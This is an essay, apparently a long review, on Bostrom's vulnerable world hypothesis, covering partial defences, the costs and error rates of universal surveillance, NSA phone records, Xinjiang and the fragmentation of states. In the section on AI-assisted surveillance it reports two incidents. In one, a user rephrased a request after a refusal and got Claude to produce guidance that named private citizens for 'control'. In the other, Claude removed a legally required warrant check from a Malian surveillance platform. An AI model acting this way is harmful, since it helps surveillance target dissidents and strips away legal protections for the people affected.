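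*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses a related problem, Pascal's mugging, in which many extremely unlikely but enormous threats make rational decisions impossible. It recommends looking for a lower limit on a threat's probability, and checking whether other threats would deserve as much attention, before acting on the size of the possible loss. Nobody has such a limit for the vulnerable world hypothesis. This matters because Bostrom holds that the case for more surveillance and global governance is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

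Bostrom thinks it would be risky to wait until a black ball appears before acting. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days to build a system that takes years. They are also slow to cooperate even when a danger is obvious. During the Cold War both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

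*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reviews theories of international relations which predict that institutions able to settle disputes between states will eventually cover the world. One of the theorists, Alexander Wendt, guessed that a world state would take about 200 years to emerge, which is slow compared with the development of biotechnology or AI. Jebari and Adler think terrorist attacks are unlikely to cause human extinction, though the death of 15 per cent of humanity is a much lower threshold.

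The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that a world government could become totalitarian and leave people with no other country to escape to. Bostrom's argument requires less than a world government, only the capacity to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilisation. States would still control trade, taxes and most other matters. However, he accepts that one superpower could in theory provide this capacity by imposing its will on everyone else in an emergency, which would hardly reassure anyone worried about tyranny.

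### Mapping technology and studying the residual

Ćirković argues that drawing balls blindly from an urn, though perhaps suitable for a thought experiment, is a poor model of invention because inventions depend on one another. Researchers could therefore map which inventions lead to which and locate the black balls before anyone reaches them. He compares this to a car mechanic finding a fault without knowing the exact specification of every part. Governments could then steer research away from the danger instead of policing people after a discovery.

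Critics might say that technology is too complex to map. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as when Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Such errors show only that the critics could be wrong. A map that marks the shortest route to a black ball would also be extremely useful to an attacker, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can spread dangerous information. A rougher map that identified whole fields rather than specific methods would be safer and could still help research funders.

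Ćirković also wants more research on what turns people into members of the apocalyptic residual, and programmes to rehabilitate them. He does not expect to reduce their number to zero, but hopes to gain some time. On Bostrom's assumptions, even a very successful programme would remove only a modest part of the risk. Ćirković also warns that oppressive surveillance would create more such people, but on the same assumptions, doubling the residual from 4,000 to 8,000 would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent. Both effects would be much larger while few people could use the weapon, so his proposals are most useful in the early years of a dangerous technology.

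### The fragile world hypothesis

Civilisation might also collapse without a black ball. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* proposes that if technology develops indefinitely, the systems people rely on will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Each invention may be harmless or even beneficial, but the danger comes from how they depend on one another.

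If a system needs all of its parts, and each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ). With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, that comes to about 63 per cent. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and distant servers, and a server failure affects its neighbours too. Car makers discovered a similar weakness in 2011, when the tsunami shut down the one Japanese factory that supplied pigment to all of their metallic paint suppliers.

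Manheim says his hypothesis would fail if new technology made every critical system sturdier rather than just more efficient, if society became so rich that it could easily afford spare capacity, or if engineers learned to spot weaknesses before they caused failures. Collapse also requires that people can't go back to simpler methods, and that one failure leads to others or many systems fail together. He thinks companies will spend too little on preventing collapse, because a company that fails loses only its own value, while the damage reaches everyone who relied on it.

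The evidence shows that efficient systems can fail in unexpected ways, but not that collapse is inevitable. The car makers, for example, lost only a few paint colours. Engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, so fragility is at least partly a design choice. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), is a later study of how whole systems contribute to catastrophe.

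Manheim observes that changing people's motives or policing them more closely would not prevent a collapse of this kind, because nobody has to intend it. He recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient. This would also help against small actors. A group that wants to paralyse a country needs to do much less if everything else depends on one factory or data centre, so fragile systems allow a few people to become dangerous with less advanced technology.

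### Whether partial measures could be enough

Bostrom thinks many limited measures are worth taking. Governments could track important laboratory equipment, check the backgrounds of people in sensitive jobs and protect whistleblowers. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. Better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks would limit the damage from an attack. He warns that these measures cover only some cases and may work only for a while.

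Partial measures could still achieve a lot together. If five measures each stopped 60 per cent of the attempts that reached them, about 1 per cent (0.4⁵) of attempts would get past all five. If 8,000 people each tried to set off an easily made bomb that kills 150,000, they would kill 1.2 billion people without the measures and 12 million with them. That is about a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold for deaths, although the economic threshold might still be passed if people fled the cities. With a disease that needs only one release, 80 successes would be as bad as 8,000. Partial measures are therefore far more promising against weapons whose damage adds up with each attack than against weapons that spread by themselves.

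The calculation also assumes that the five measures fail independently. Someone clever enough to get past a background check may also know how to deceive a DNA supplier, in which case the supplier's check adds little. Measures that work in different ways, such as customer screening and cleaner indoor air, are less likely to fail together.

The online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease without mass surveillance, if they were cheap enough compared with the attack. One reader answered that a black ball devastates civilisation by default, so by definition masks would not be enough to stop it. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it makes part of his conclusion true by definition. Whether any real technology will be that hard to defend against is an empirical question. Nielsen makes the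 related point that an invention's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire engines and building codes.

Another reader pointed out that discovering an antidote does not make anyone safe. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere, all the time. A vaccine that is still in the laboratory when an epidemic begins will come too late for many people.

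### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. His point is that a vulnerable world could still protect itself, so civilisation would not necessarily be doomed if the hypothesis were true.

Bostrom's argument gives one reason in favour of universal surveillance and global government, which people would have to weigh against the danger of tyranny and many other considerations. He doesn't judge whether either is justified overall, and he adds that his silence about the objections doesn't mean he thinks they are weak.

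Readers often miss this, partly because of the paper's wording. Its opening summary states that a general capacity to deal with easily used weapons of mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before anyone invents the weapon. In the discussion under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, readers complained that the essay treated Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation, and its author replied by citing that summary. The wording supports both sides to some extent, because it describes what complete protection would require without claiming that such protection would be worthwhile. The essay's author also argued that surveillance would not work even for someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe, because a government with that much power might fail to stop an epidemic, or might start one to keep its position.

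## Preventing attacks through universal surveillance

Security services already stop some attacks by watching people they suspect. Bostrom considers watching everybody, closely enough to stop an attacker who is still preparing. He considers this because he thinks secrecy, deterrence and controls on materials would all fail against a weapon that was easy enough to make.

### The High-tech Panopticon

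In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the original panopticon, a prison where one guard could look into every cell and the prisoners could never tell whether the guard was looking. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would place everyone on Earth under similar surveillance.

Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to work out in real time what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", an office complex staffed day and night.

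A "freedom officer" then watches and listens. The officer may use the tag to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better camera view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People can take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most buildings and vehicles.

The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors check what the officers do. Bostrom offers the system as an illustration rather than a proposal, and names like "freedom tag" are almost certainly ironic.

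Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would record everything the plotter typed or read. But the system can stop an attack only if the preparation looks different from innocent activity and takes long enough for someone to intervene. Footage might show that a person is assembling a bomb, but it would be much harder to tell what a biologist moving clear liquid between tubes is doing, since work on a vaccine can look exactly like work on a weapon.

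### What it would cost

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom estimated that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, assuming about $140 per person a year. At market exchange rates, it would have cost about 1.2 per cent that year, but economic growth has since made his estimate correct on that measure. The world now has about 8.3 billion people and produces a little over $120 trillion a year, so monitoring everyone would cost about $1.16 trillion a year, or roughly 0.95 per cent of output.

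The figure of $140 per person per year is a guess about future prices. It allows 38 cents a day for the tag, the data connection, the computing and the staff. Staff costs depend on how often the software raises an alarm. If it flagged each person once a week and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, the stations would need about 18 million officers. At $10,000 a year each, they would account for $22 of the $140. With one alarm per person per day, the officers alone would cost more than $140 per person.

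The burden would also be very uneven. In a country that produces less than $700 per person a year, $140 is more than a fifth of output, so richer countries would have to pay. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Those savings depend on the system working as intended.

### Finding 8,000 people among 8 billion

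If the apocalyptic residual is again one person in a million, 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would each be willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment. Bostrom thinks the true share could plausibly be higher.

Suppose a test identifies 99 per cent of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 7,920 plotters and misses 80. It also flags about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter it finds. Bostrom imagines that after losing a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This test would flag about ten times as many innocent people per plotter, even though it is far more accurate than any known test of a person's intentions.

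Retesting the flagged people helps a great deal if the new test makes different mistakes. The table assumes that all tests are equally accurate and that their errors are unrelated.

| | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Plotters missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 7,920 | 8 million | 80 |
| After two tests | 7,841 | 8,000 | 159 |
| After three tests | 7,762 | 8 | 238 |

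Each extra test clears innocent people but lets more plotters go. In practice the errors would be related, because if one program wrongly flags a virologist, the next probably will too. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged people also failed the second test, 800,000 of them would remain on the list instead of 8,000.

Physical evidence is more useful than a second opinion about someone's behaviour. An inspector who visits a flagged person can look for a weapon or the equipment to make one. At an hour per visit, 4,000 inspectors could check 8 million people in a year.

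Under continuous monitoring, the software would in effect repeat its test every day. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people daily, there would be 8 million false alarms a day, and visiting everyone flagged would take about 1.5 million inspectors. An innocent person could expect a visit about once every three years. The system would also have many chances to detect a real plot. With only a 5 per cent chance of detection on any given day, it would still catch 99.4 per cent of plotters who needed 100 days to prepare, but only 14 per cent of those who needed three. These detection rates assume that each day's chance is independent, whereas a plotter who has found a blind spot can keep using it.

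Eighty missed plotters might destroy eighty cities, an unprecedented catastrophe that most of humanity would still survive. But if one release of a disease could kill billions, and all 8,000 people tried, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all.

### Evidence from phone records and data mining

No country has tried anything as thorough as the High-tech Panopticon, but the United States searched large collections of data for terrorists after September 2001. In the best-documented programme, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, collected the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records listed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said.

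An NSA analyst could search from a phone number only if one of 22 officials found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts that no other number shared, three steps would reach a million numbers. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), delivered to Congress, reports that from 2012 the NSA's database also ran these searches automatically for every approved number and stored the results together.

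The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency chaired by Medine, reviewed the programme with access to classified material and found that it had shown "minimal value". The board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme's records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It mostly duplicated what the FBI already knew or showed that foreign plots had no American connection.

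The board found no evidence of deliberate abuse, although the NSA had repeatedly broken the rules by accident because the system was so large and complicated. It still thought the programme did harm, because people with lawful reasons to keep a conversation private, such as a journalist's sources, may stop calling if the government stores a record of every call.

The narrower NSA call-records programme that followed did little better. Setzer (2020) reported in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* that it gave the FBI unique information in only two cases between 2015 and 2019. In one case the FBI checked a person and took no further action, and in the other it opened an investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

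The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion about Britain's bulk powers. According to the UK government, it found that bulk interception was of "vital utility" and that other methods could not match it. The reviewers thought that one or more hostages would very probably have died without it after a kidnapping in Afghanistan. The review considered only whether the powers were useful in operations. The British and American findings are compatible, since intercepting messages reveals more than a list of calls does, and rescuing known hostages is a different task from discovering an unknown plot.

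*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) is about discovering unknown plots. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They accepted tracing a suspect's contacts but objected to searching everyone's records for patterns that might indicate a terrorist. A bank can train software on thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so there is little data to train software on.

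Their main example was Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Asher searched its records for likely terrorists by criteria that included religion and ethnicity. The final list had 1,200 names, including five of the hijackers. More than 99 per cent of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew what kind of people had carried out the attack.

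Asher's list is more impressive than Jonas and Harper acknowledged. One name in 240 belonged to a hijacker, compared with about one in 16 million American residents. But nobody knows whether the same method would have worked before the attack.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, answered Jonas and Harper before the Senate Judiciary Committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He argued that a real system would start with a higher-risk group and look more closely at fewer people at each stage, rather than search the whole population once and treat every match as a terrorist. He added that software could learn to recognise activities that are more common than attacks and often precede them, such as identity theft or buying weapons, and that investigators who found one real plotter could trace the associates whom earlier stages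 had missed.

Trying to avoid detection can give a plotter away. Taipale recalled that British forces fighting the Irish Republican Army would set up a roadblock on a main road and watch the side roads for anyone who turned off to avoid it. Taipale accepted that multi-stage screening still needed testing in real conditions.

Jonas, Harper and Taipale all relied on plotters having links to one another. The September 11 hijackers shared addresses, a credit card and a frequent flyer number, and one was listed under his own name in the San Diego telephone directory. The CIA had known about two of them since January 2000, but the FBI did not begin looking for one of these men until August 2001, when it gave a single agent 30 days to find him. Following that lead properly might have disrupted the plot without surveillance of anyone else. A person who works alone with an AI model has no such network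 to trace. Taipale assumed that an attack big enough to threaten a nation would "generally still require some form of organization", but new technology puts that assumption in doubt.

Secrecy makes these questions hard to settle. Harper (2007) told the same committee that outsiders often could not determine which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked. Chatham House (2019) was more hopeful about newer tools, arguing that well-regulated predictive AI could protect people from terrorism and make policing fairer. The American record is evidence against collecting everything in the hope that it will prove useful, but it does not show that making everyone wear a camera would fail, because the cameras would capture far more than telephone records do.

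### AI-assisted surveillance by 2026

The Chinese region of Xinjiang probably comes closest to a working example of universal surveillance. Police there have combined cameras, checkpoints, phone inspections and informers in a system that picks out people for investigation, most of them from the Uyghur minority. According to a police bulletin published in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *China Cables* (2019), the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

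Chinese officials credit their policies with the absence of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since the end of 2016. Surveillance and mass detention may well have prevented some attacks. But if officials detain most of the people the software flags, nobody finds out how many of them were innocent.

Anthropic investigated customers who used Claude for surveillance between January and July 2026, and linked one operation to the Chinese apparatus that monitors religious groups. A unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and others included a section on what officials could use to pressure them.

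In another Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring, a coercive summons or stopping them from petitioning the authorities. In Iran, a unit linked to the security forces analysed 155,216 Twitter posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to watch.

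The case from Mali shows how little labour a national surveillance system now requires. One person, probably an independent consultant in the capital, used Claude to design a platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice when they change phones, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a file on any given phone number. The platform runs on the intelligence service's own computers with its own AI models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

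Mali's government is fighting jihadist insurgents, so it has a real reason to intercept calls. But human rights groups have documented its security services abducting journalists and opposition members. In nearly all the surveillance cases that Anthropic described, the operators worked for or alongside governments that were watching dissidents, minorities and exiles. The company was looking for misuse, so it would not have reported a police force that used AI properly to stop a bombing. Its cases therefore cannot show how well AI prevents attacks.

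Outsiders can also steal what a surveillance system collects. The hackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence found flaws in camera streaming services and gained access to users' live video. A worldwide network of tags would be an extremely valuable target for intelligence services and blackmailers, and an attacker who broke into it could also learn when the police were coming.

### Why every country would have to take part

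If 99 per cent of humanity wore tags, about 80 million people would not. If one person in a million were dangerous, 80 of the world's 8,000 dangerous people would be among those without tags, and the rest would have a strong reason to move to unmonitored places. Partial coverage would still prevent most of the harm from weapons such as bombs, where the total damage depends on the number of attacks, and border guards could search for them. But if a disease needed only one release to spread widely, a single unmonitored country could make the whole effort useless.

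Some officials might also go unmonitored, because governments would probably exempt soldiers, spies and weapons scientists to protect their secrets. If they exempted ten million people, about ten would be willing to destroy a city, and some of those ten might have better laboratories than any terrorist. Bruce Ivins, the army researcher blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had permission to handle anthrax.

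A pact among governments would be the least drastic way to extend surveillance to the whole world. Each state would monitor its own population and let foreign inspectors check that it left nobody out. Nuclear inspectors can count containers and seal doors, but surveillance inspectors would have to examine software, data and the list of exemptions. They could miss a hidden laboratory unless they had enough access to see many state secrets. Countries whose constitutions protect privacy would also have to amend them, and any of these countries could refuse.

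One dominant power could force other states to join a universal surveillance system, but nine states have nuclear weapons, and some might fight rather than let a rival monitor their generals. States would have to create a world government first, but once it existed, it would not have to persuade anyone to join. Under either arrangement, the people who controlled the system would have no outside rival to restrain them.

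### Building the system early

A dangerous discovery might leave no time to build a worldwide surveillance system, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off. Governments would install the sensors, train the staff and agree on the rules, but turn on the intrusive functions only in an emergency.

Bostrom accepts that universal surveillance would itself be dangerous. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful a tool if a government ever panicked or turned malicious. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and agrees that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to abuse it.

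If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that someone would take over the surveillance system and use it to rule, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 per cent. Requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's use would reduce the risk. If five bodies had to agree, and each had a separate 10 per cent chance of falling under the ruler's control in a given year, all five would do so in the same year only once in 100,000 years on average. But a coup or a frightened parliament could influence all five together. A safeguard in software also lasts only as long as its maintainers want to keep it, as the Malian warrant check shows.

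Bostrom replies that refusing to build the system may not prevent someone else from building it. After a catastrophe, a terrified government might build a much cruder one with no safeguards. A careful project begun in calm times could make that less likely, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. This is a reasonable argument for designing safeguards and deciding on emergency limits in advance. It is a weaker argument for installing the cameras, because having them already in place would make it easier for a panicking government to set up a system without safeguards.

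A standby system might also fail when people needed it. Its designers could test it on volunteers, but they would have to switch it on to learn how often it raised false alarms among billions of people and whether it recognised real preparations for an attack that nobody had yet carried out.

### Permanent dictatorship and war

The economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that protecting against catastrophe could itself lead to one. He attributed the end of the twentieth century's totalitarian governments partly to succession, since Stalin and Mao built systems of terror that their successors relaxed. He also pointed to the existence of freer and richer countries, which let even loyal officials see that people lived better elsewhere.

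Better surveillance could help a ruler choose a reliable successor and detect doubts among officials, and a world government would leave no other countries to serve as an example. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He raised this to 25 per cent if the world came under a single government, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall. He admitted that these were guesses, but the large difference between them counts against universal surveillance, which would have to cover every country to protect people from the worst weapons.

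Amodei expects AI to free dictators from depending on people who might refuse orders, and to help them find opponents early. A powerful model could read billions of conversations and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. The government could then break up an opposition before its members had found one another. Amodei thinks several rival dictatorships could each control their own population this way, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, without a world government. None of the populations would have their own AI to resist with.

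Amodei worries about democracies too, because the fewer people an abuse requires, the less likely it is that one of them will object. He points out that the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Nobody could have listened to all the recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and estimate each citizen's loyalties. He thinks democracies should never conduct domestic mass surveillance, and would support new laws or even a constitutional amendment against it. He also wants democracies to keep a lead in AI and use it to contain dictatorships, a policy that would benefit his company.

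A dictatorship with universal surveillance may not be permanent. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as generals and ministers removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. A surveillance system that exempted the elite would therefore leave the most common threat to dictators in place. A ruler who made the generals wear tags as well might be much harder to remove, although the people running the monitoring stations could then threaten the ruler.

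Universal surveillance would also cause milder harm under any government. Bostrom notes that people who expect everything they say to be recorded may become cautious and conventional. People with unpopular beliefs would lose the protection of anonymity, even if the majority had no wish to persecute them.

Bostrom also concedes that better control at home may make war worse. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. A government that could find every draft evader and silence every protest could keep fighting long after its people wanted to stop. Surveillance might instead help rivals verify each other's compliance with a disarmament treaty. But he thinks it at least as plausible that, without a reliable way to settle international disputes, surveillance would on balance make conflict between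 states more dangerous.

### Warrants, private searches and watching the watchers

Narrower designs do not try to catch everyone. Under a warrant system, police must convince a judge that they have specific reasons to suspect a particular person or place. This limits the number of searches and lets someone outside the police refuse them. It works well when there is a lead to follow, as there was with the September 11 hijackers, but it would have done little against Kaczynski, who for years gave investigators almost nothing to take to a judge.

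Judges can also hear too little of the opposing argument. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance usually hears only from government lawyers. Former judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that this was acceptable in cases about one suspect, but that they would have made better decisions about whole new programmes if someone had argued the other side. The board recommended a panel of private lawyers to make those arguments.

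Privacy-preserving search tries to examine many people's data without exposing it. Suppose a government wants to know whether anyone on its watchlist has booked a flight. Cryptographic methods let its computers and the airline's find the names that appear on both the watchlist and the passenger list, while the government learns nothing about the other passengers and the airline never sees the watchlist. Taipale proposed a broader version called selective revelation. Software would search records without showing names, and an analyst who found a suspicious match would have to justify each request for more detail, to a judge if necessary. A tamper-proof log would record every search.

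Such methods do not make the underlying test more accurate. A test that wrongly flagged 8 million people would still do so, but further automated checks might clear most of them before anyone learned their names, which would be much better for them. The methods work best when investigators know exactly what they are looking for, so they may be better suited to detecting [dangerous purchases] than dangerous intentions.

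David Brin, a physicist and novelist, proposed a different remedy in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cheap cameras to become widespread no matter what anyone did, and thought citizens should be able to watch officials as closely as officials watched them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that watching each other would not make citizens and officials equal, because a police officer can arrest someone based on what he learns and a citizen usually can't. Opening every camera to everyone would also help stalkers, and help terrorists choose targets.

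Citizens could still see how officials used the system without seeing the recordings. A monitoring station could publish how many feeds its officers opened, why they opened them, and how many revealed a real plot. The history of the American phone records suggests that such disclosure matters. The NSA began collecting the records in late 2001, and the public learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it in June 2013. Less than eight months later, the oversight board reported that the programme had hardly helped.

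## A world in which central authority breaks up

Universal surveillance requires governments strong enough to run it. Cheap weapons could instead leave governments too weak to protect people. Central authority could then break up into many bodies, each guarding and ruling its own members or territory.

Central authority can break up when a state cannot protect people and someone else steps in, as militias did in Somalia after the government fell in 1991. It can also break up when people who are already fairly safe would rather live in a smaller or voluntary community. For example, French-speaking districts of the Swiss canton of Bern voted to form their own canton, Jura, which was created in 1979, and the town of Moutier joined it in January 2026. The people of Jura did not have to organise their own defence because they still had the Swiss army and federal courts, while Somalis had lost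 their national army and courts.

Communities that the state has failed to protect can also choose to govern themselves. In April 2011 residents of Cherán, a Mexican town of about 20,000 people, drove out illegal loggers backed by a drug cartel. They then expelled the police and the political parties, whom they accused of complicity. Mexico's Supreme Court later upheld the town's right to govern itself by its own customs, and the town still receives public money.

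### From repeated attacks to private protectors

Most accounts of fragmentation by failure describe a similar sequence. Attacks continue and the police cannot stop them, so people who can afford it pay for their own guards, walls and cameras. They then see less reason to fund a public service they hardly use. Tax revenue falls, and the service gets worse for everyone else. Poorer people eventually turn to whichever company, militia or gang nearby offers protection in return for money or obedience.

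| Step | Historical example | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks continue despite the state's efforts | Viking raids on the Frankish kingdom | Whether a few people with drones, malware or germs could keep up such pressure |
| Those who can pay buy protection | South Africa, with over half a million active private guards and fewer than 200,000 police employees | Very little, since this is common |
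| Tax revenue and trust fall | Russia in the 1990s, where many firms evaded taxes and paid gangs for protection | Whether it could happen in a rich state with a working tax office |
| Local or corporate protectors take over | The Sicilian mafia; the Hudson's Bay Company | Whether technology companies would want to govern |
| Safety becomes unequal | All of the above | Whether money could also buy safety from an engineered disease |

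The Frankish kingdom is the closest example of the whole sequence. In 845 its king, Charles the Bald, paid Viking raiders 7,000 pounds of silver to leave Paris. Royal armies were too slow to catch men who came and went by river, so local lords fortified their own land. In 864 Charles ordered them to pull down any castles they had built without his permission, but the order had little lasting effect. In 911 a later king gave land around Rouen to a Viking leader, Rollo, in return for keeping other Vikings out. By about 1000, in much of France, the holder of a single castle could judge and tax the people around it. Historians dispute how much of this the raids caused, because members of the royal family were also fighting one another.

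The step from private guards to falling taxes is the least certain, because a household that hires guards today still owes its taxes. The rich could stop paying only if they moved beyond the tax collector's reach, hid their income or persuaded voters to let them off. Suppose they could do so in a city that spends $100 million a year on protection, where 1,000 rich households pay $40,000 each and 60,000 others pay $1,000 each. If private protection cost $10,000 per household, each rich household would save $30,000 by opting out. The others would then have to pay about $1,667 each or accept 40 per cent less protection, which would give the next richest a reason to opt out too.

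No rich, peaceful state has yet broken up in this way. Russia's government regained control of taxes and gangs in the 2000s, so a state that has gone through several of the steps may still recover.

### The scenarios of 2010 and 2012

In 2010 the Rockefeller Foundation's *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development* described four possible worlds, two of which resemble universal surveillance and fragmentation. It called its scenarios "stories, not forecasts". The four worlds came from combining the two uncertainties that workshop participants thought most important: how closely countries would trade and cooperate, and how well societies would adapt to change.

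In "Lock Step", countries stay connected but adapt badly. An influenza pandemic in 2012 infects nearly a fifth of humanity and kills 8 million people in seven months. Governments impose quarantines and temperature checks, then keep and extend their new powers after the disease fades. Citizens in rich countries accept biometric identity cards in exchange for safety. People tire of these controls only by about 2025, and protesters bring down Nigeria's government the following year.

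In "Hack Attack", societies adapt just as badly and countries stop cooperating. A terrorist bombing, earthquakes and famine leave governments without money, and criminals take advantage. Hackers forge the seals meant to prove goods are genuine. Tainted vaccines kill children, and frightened parents stop vaccinating. The rich build fortresses with armed guards, while everyone else trusts whoever can keep them alive, and in some places feudalism returns. The criminals in this story are more a result of weak government than a cause of it, since debt and disaster cause most of the harm.

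The Rockefeller Foundation's "Lock Step" and "Hack Attack" scenarios differ in how far countries cooperate, but in both, people cope badly with shocks. In the foundation's other two scenarios, people adapt well, and neither strict control nor warlords dominate. This suggests that a society's ability to absorb an attack may matter as much as its government's power.

Covid-19 was a partial test of "Lock Step". Governments closed borders and confined people to their homes much as the story described, but most had dropped nearly all of these restrictions within about three years. China kept some of the strictest, then abandoned most of them in December 2022, after protests in several cities the month before. In the scenario, people tolerated such controls for 13 years. "Hack Attack" correctly imagined the Taliban retaking Afghanistan after an American withdrawal, though six years too early. The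 general collapse of public finances it described has not happened.

The National Intelligence Council does long-range forecasting for the US intelligence agencies. Its 2012 report *Global Trends 2030* predicted that by 2030 individuals and small groups would be able to use precision weapons, cyberattacks and biological weapons to commit violence on a scale once possible only for states. The report linked this to "individual empowerment", a trend it described as virtually certain to continue as people became richer, healthier, better educated and better connected.

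One of its four scenarios, "Nonstate World", describes a world that fragments mostly by choice. An international elite and a growing middle class distrust national governments and work around them. Cities, companies and charities take the lead on problems such as food supply, and some governments hand over zones where outsiders write the laws. Attackers also gain power. Hackers cut the electricity in several Middle Eastern cities until the authorities release political prisoners. After an amateur's experiments almost let a deadly virus escape, nobody in the scenario wants to do without the nation-state.

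"Nonstate World" now looks wrong about who would take over from governments. It predicted that philanthropy would matter more than official aid. But when the United States closed its aid agency in 2025, private donors could not replace it. The agency had been spending about four times as much a year as the Gates Foundation. The Quincy Institute's *A World Dividing*, a brief highly critical of President Trump's trade policy, argues that American withdrawal from managing world trade and finance is drawing in China, in which case one state is taking over from another.

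The council's forecast about small groups has been most accurate about computer intrusion, while biological attacks on the scale it predicted have not happened. Another of its scenarios has ten new countries appearing in Africa, but no new state has joined the United Nations since South Sudan in 2011.

### New medievalism

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, considered whether the system of states might give way to a "new medievalism". A medieval king shared authority with the lords below him and the pope above him, and his subjects had loyalties to all of them. Bull pictured a British government that shared so much power with Scotland and Wales, and with European and world bodies, that nobody could call it supreme. He looked for signs of this, including the return of private violence across borders, and concluded that states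 were still in charge. He also warned that a new medieval order might be more violent than a world of states, as the original had been.

In a RAND study, *U.S.-China rivalry in a neomedieval world*, Heath, Kong and Dale-Huang (2023) argued that a neomedieval age had already begun around 2000. They listed its features as weakening states, fragmenting societies, unbalanced economies, pervasive threats and a return to informal kinds of warfare. They used the term to describe weakness, whereas Bull used it to describe overlapping authority, which does not require states to be weak. A country such as Denmark can share a good deal of authority with the European Union and still collect taxes and police its streets very well.

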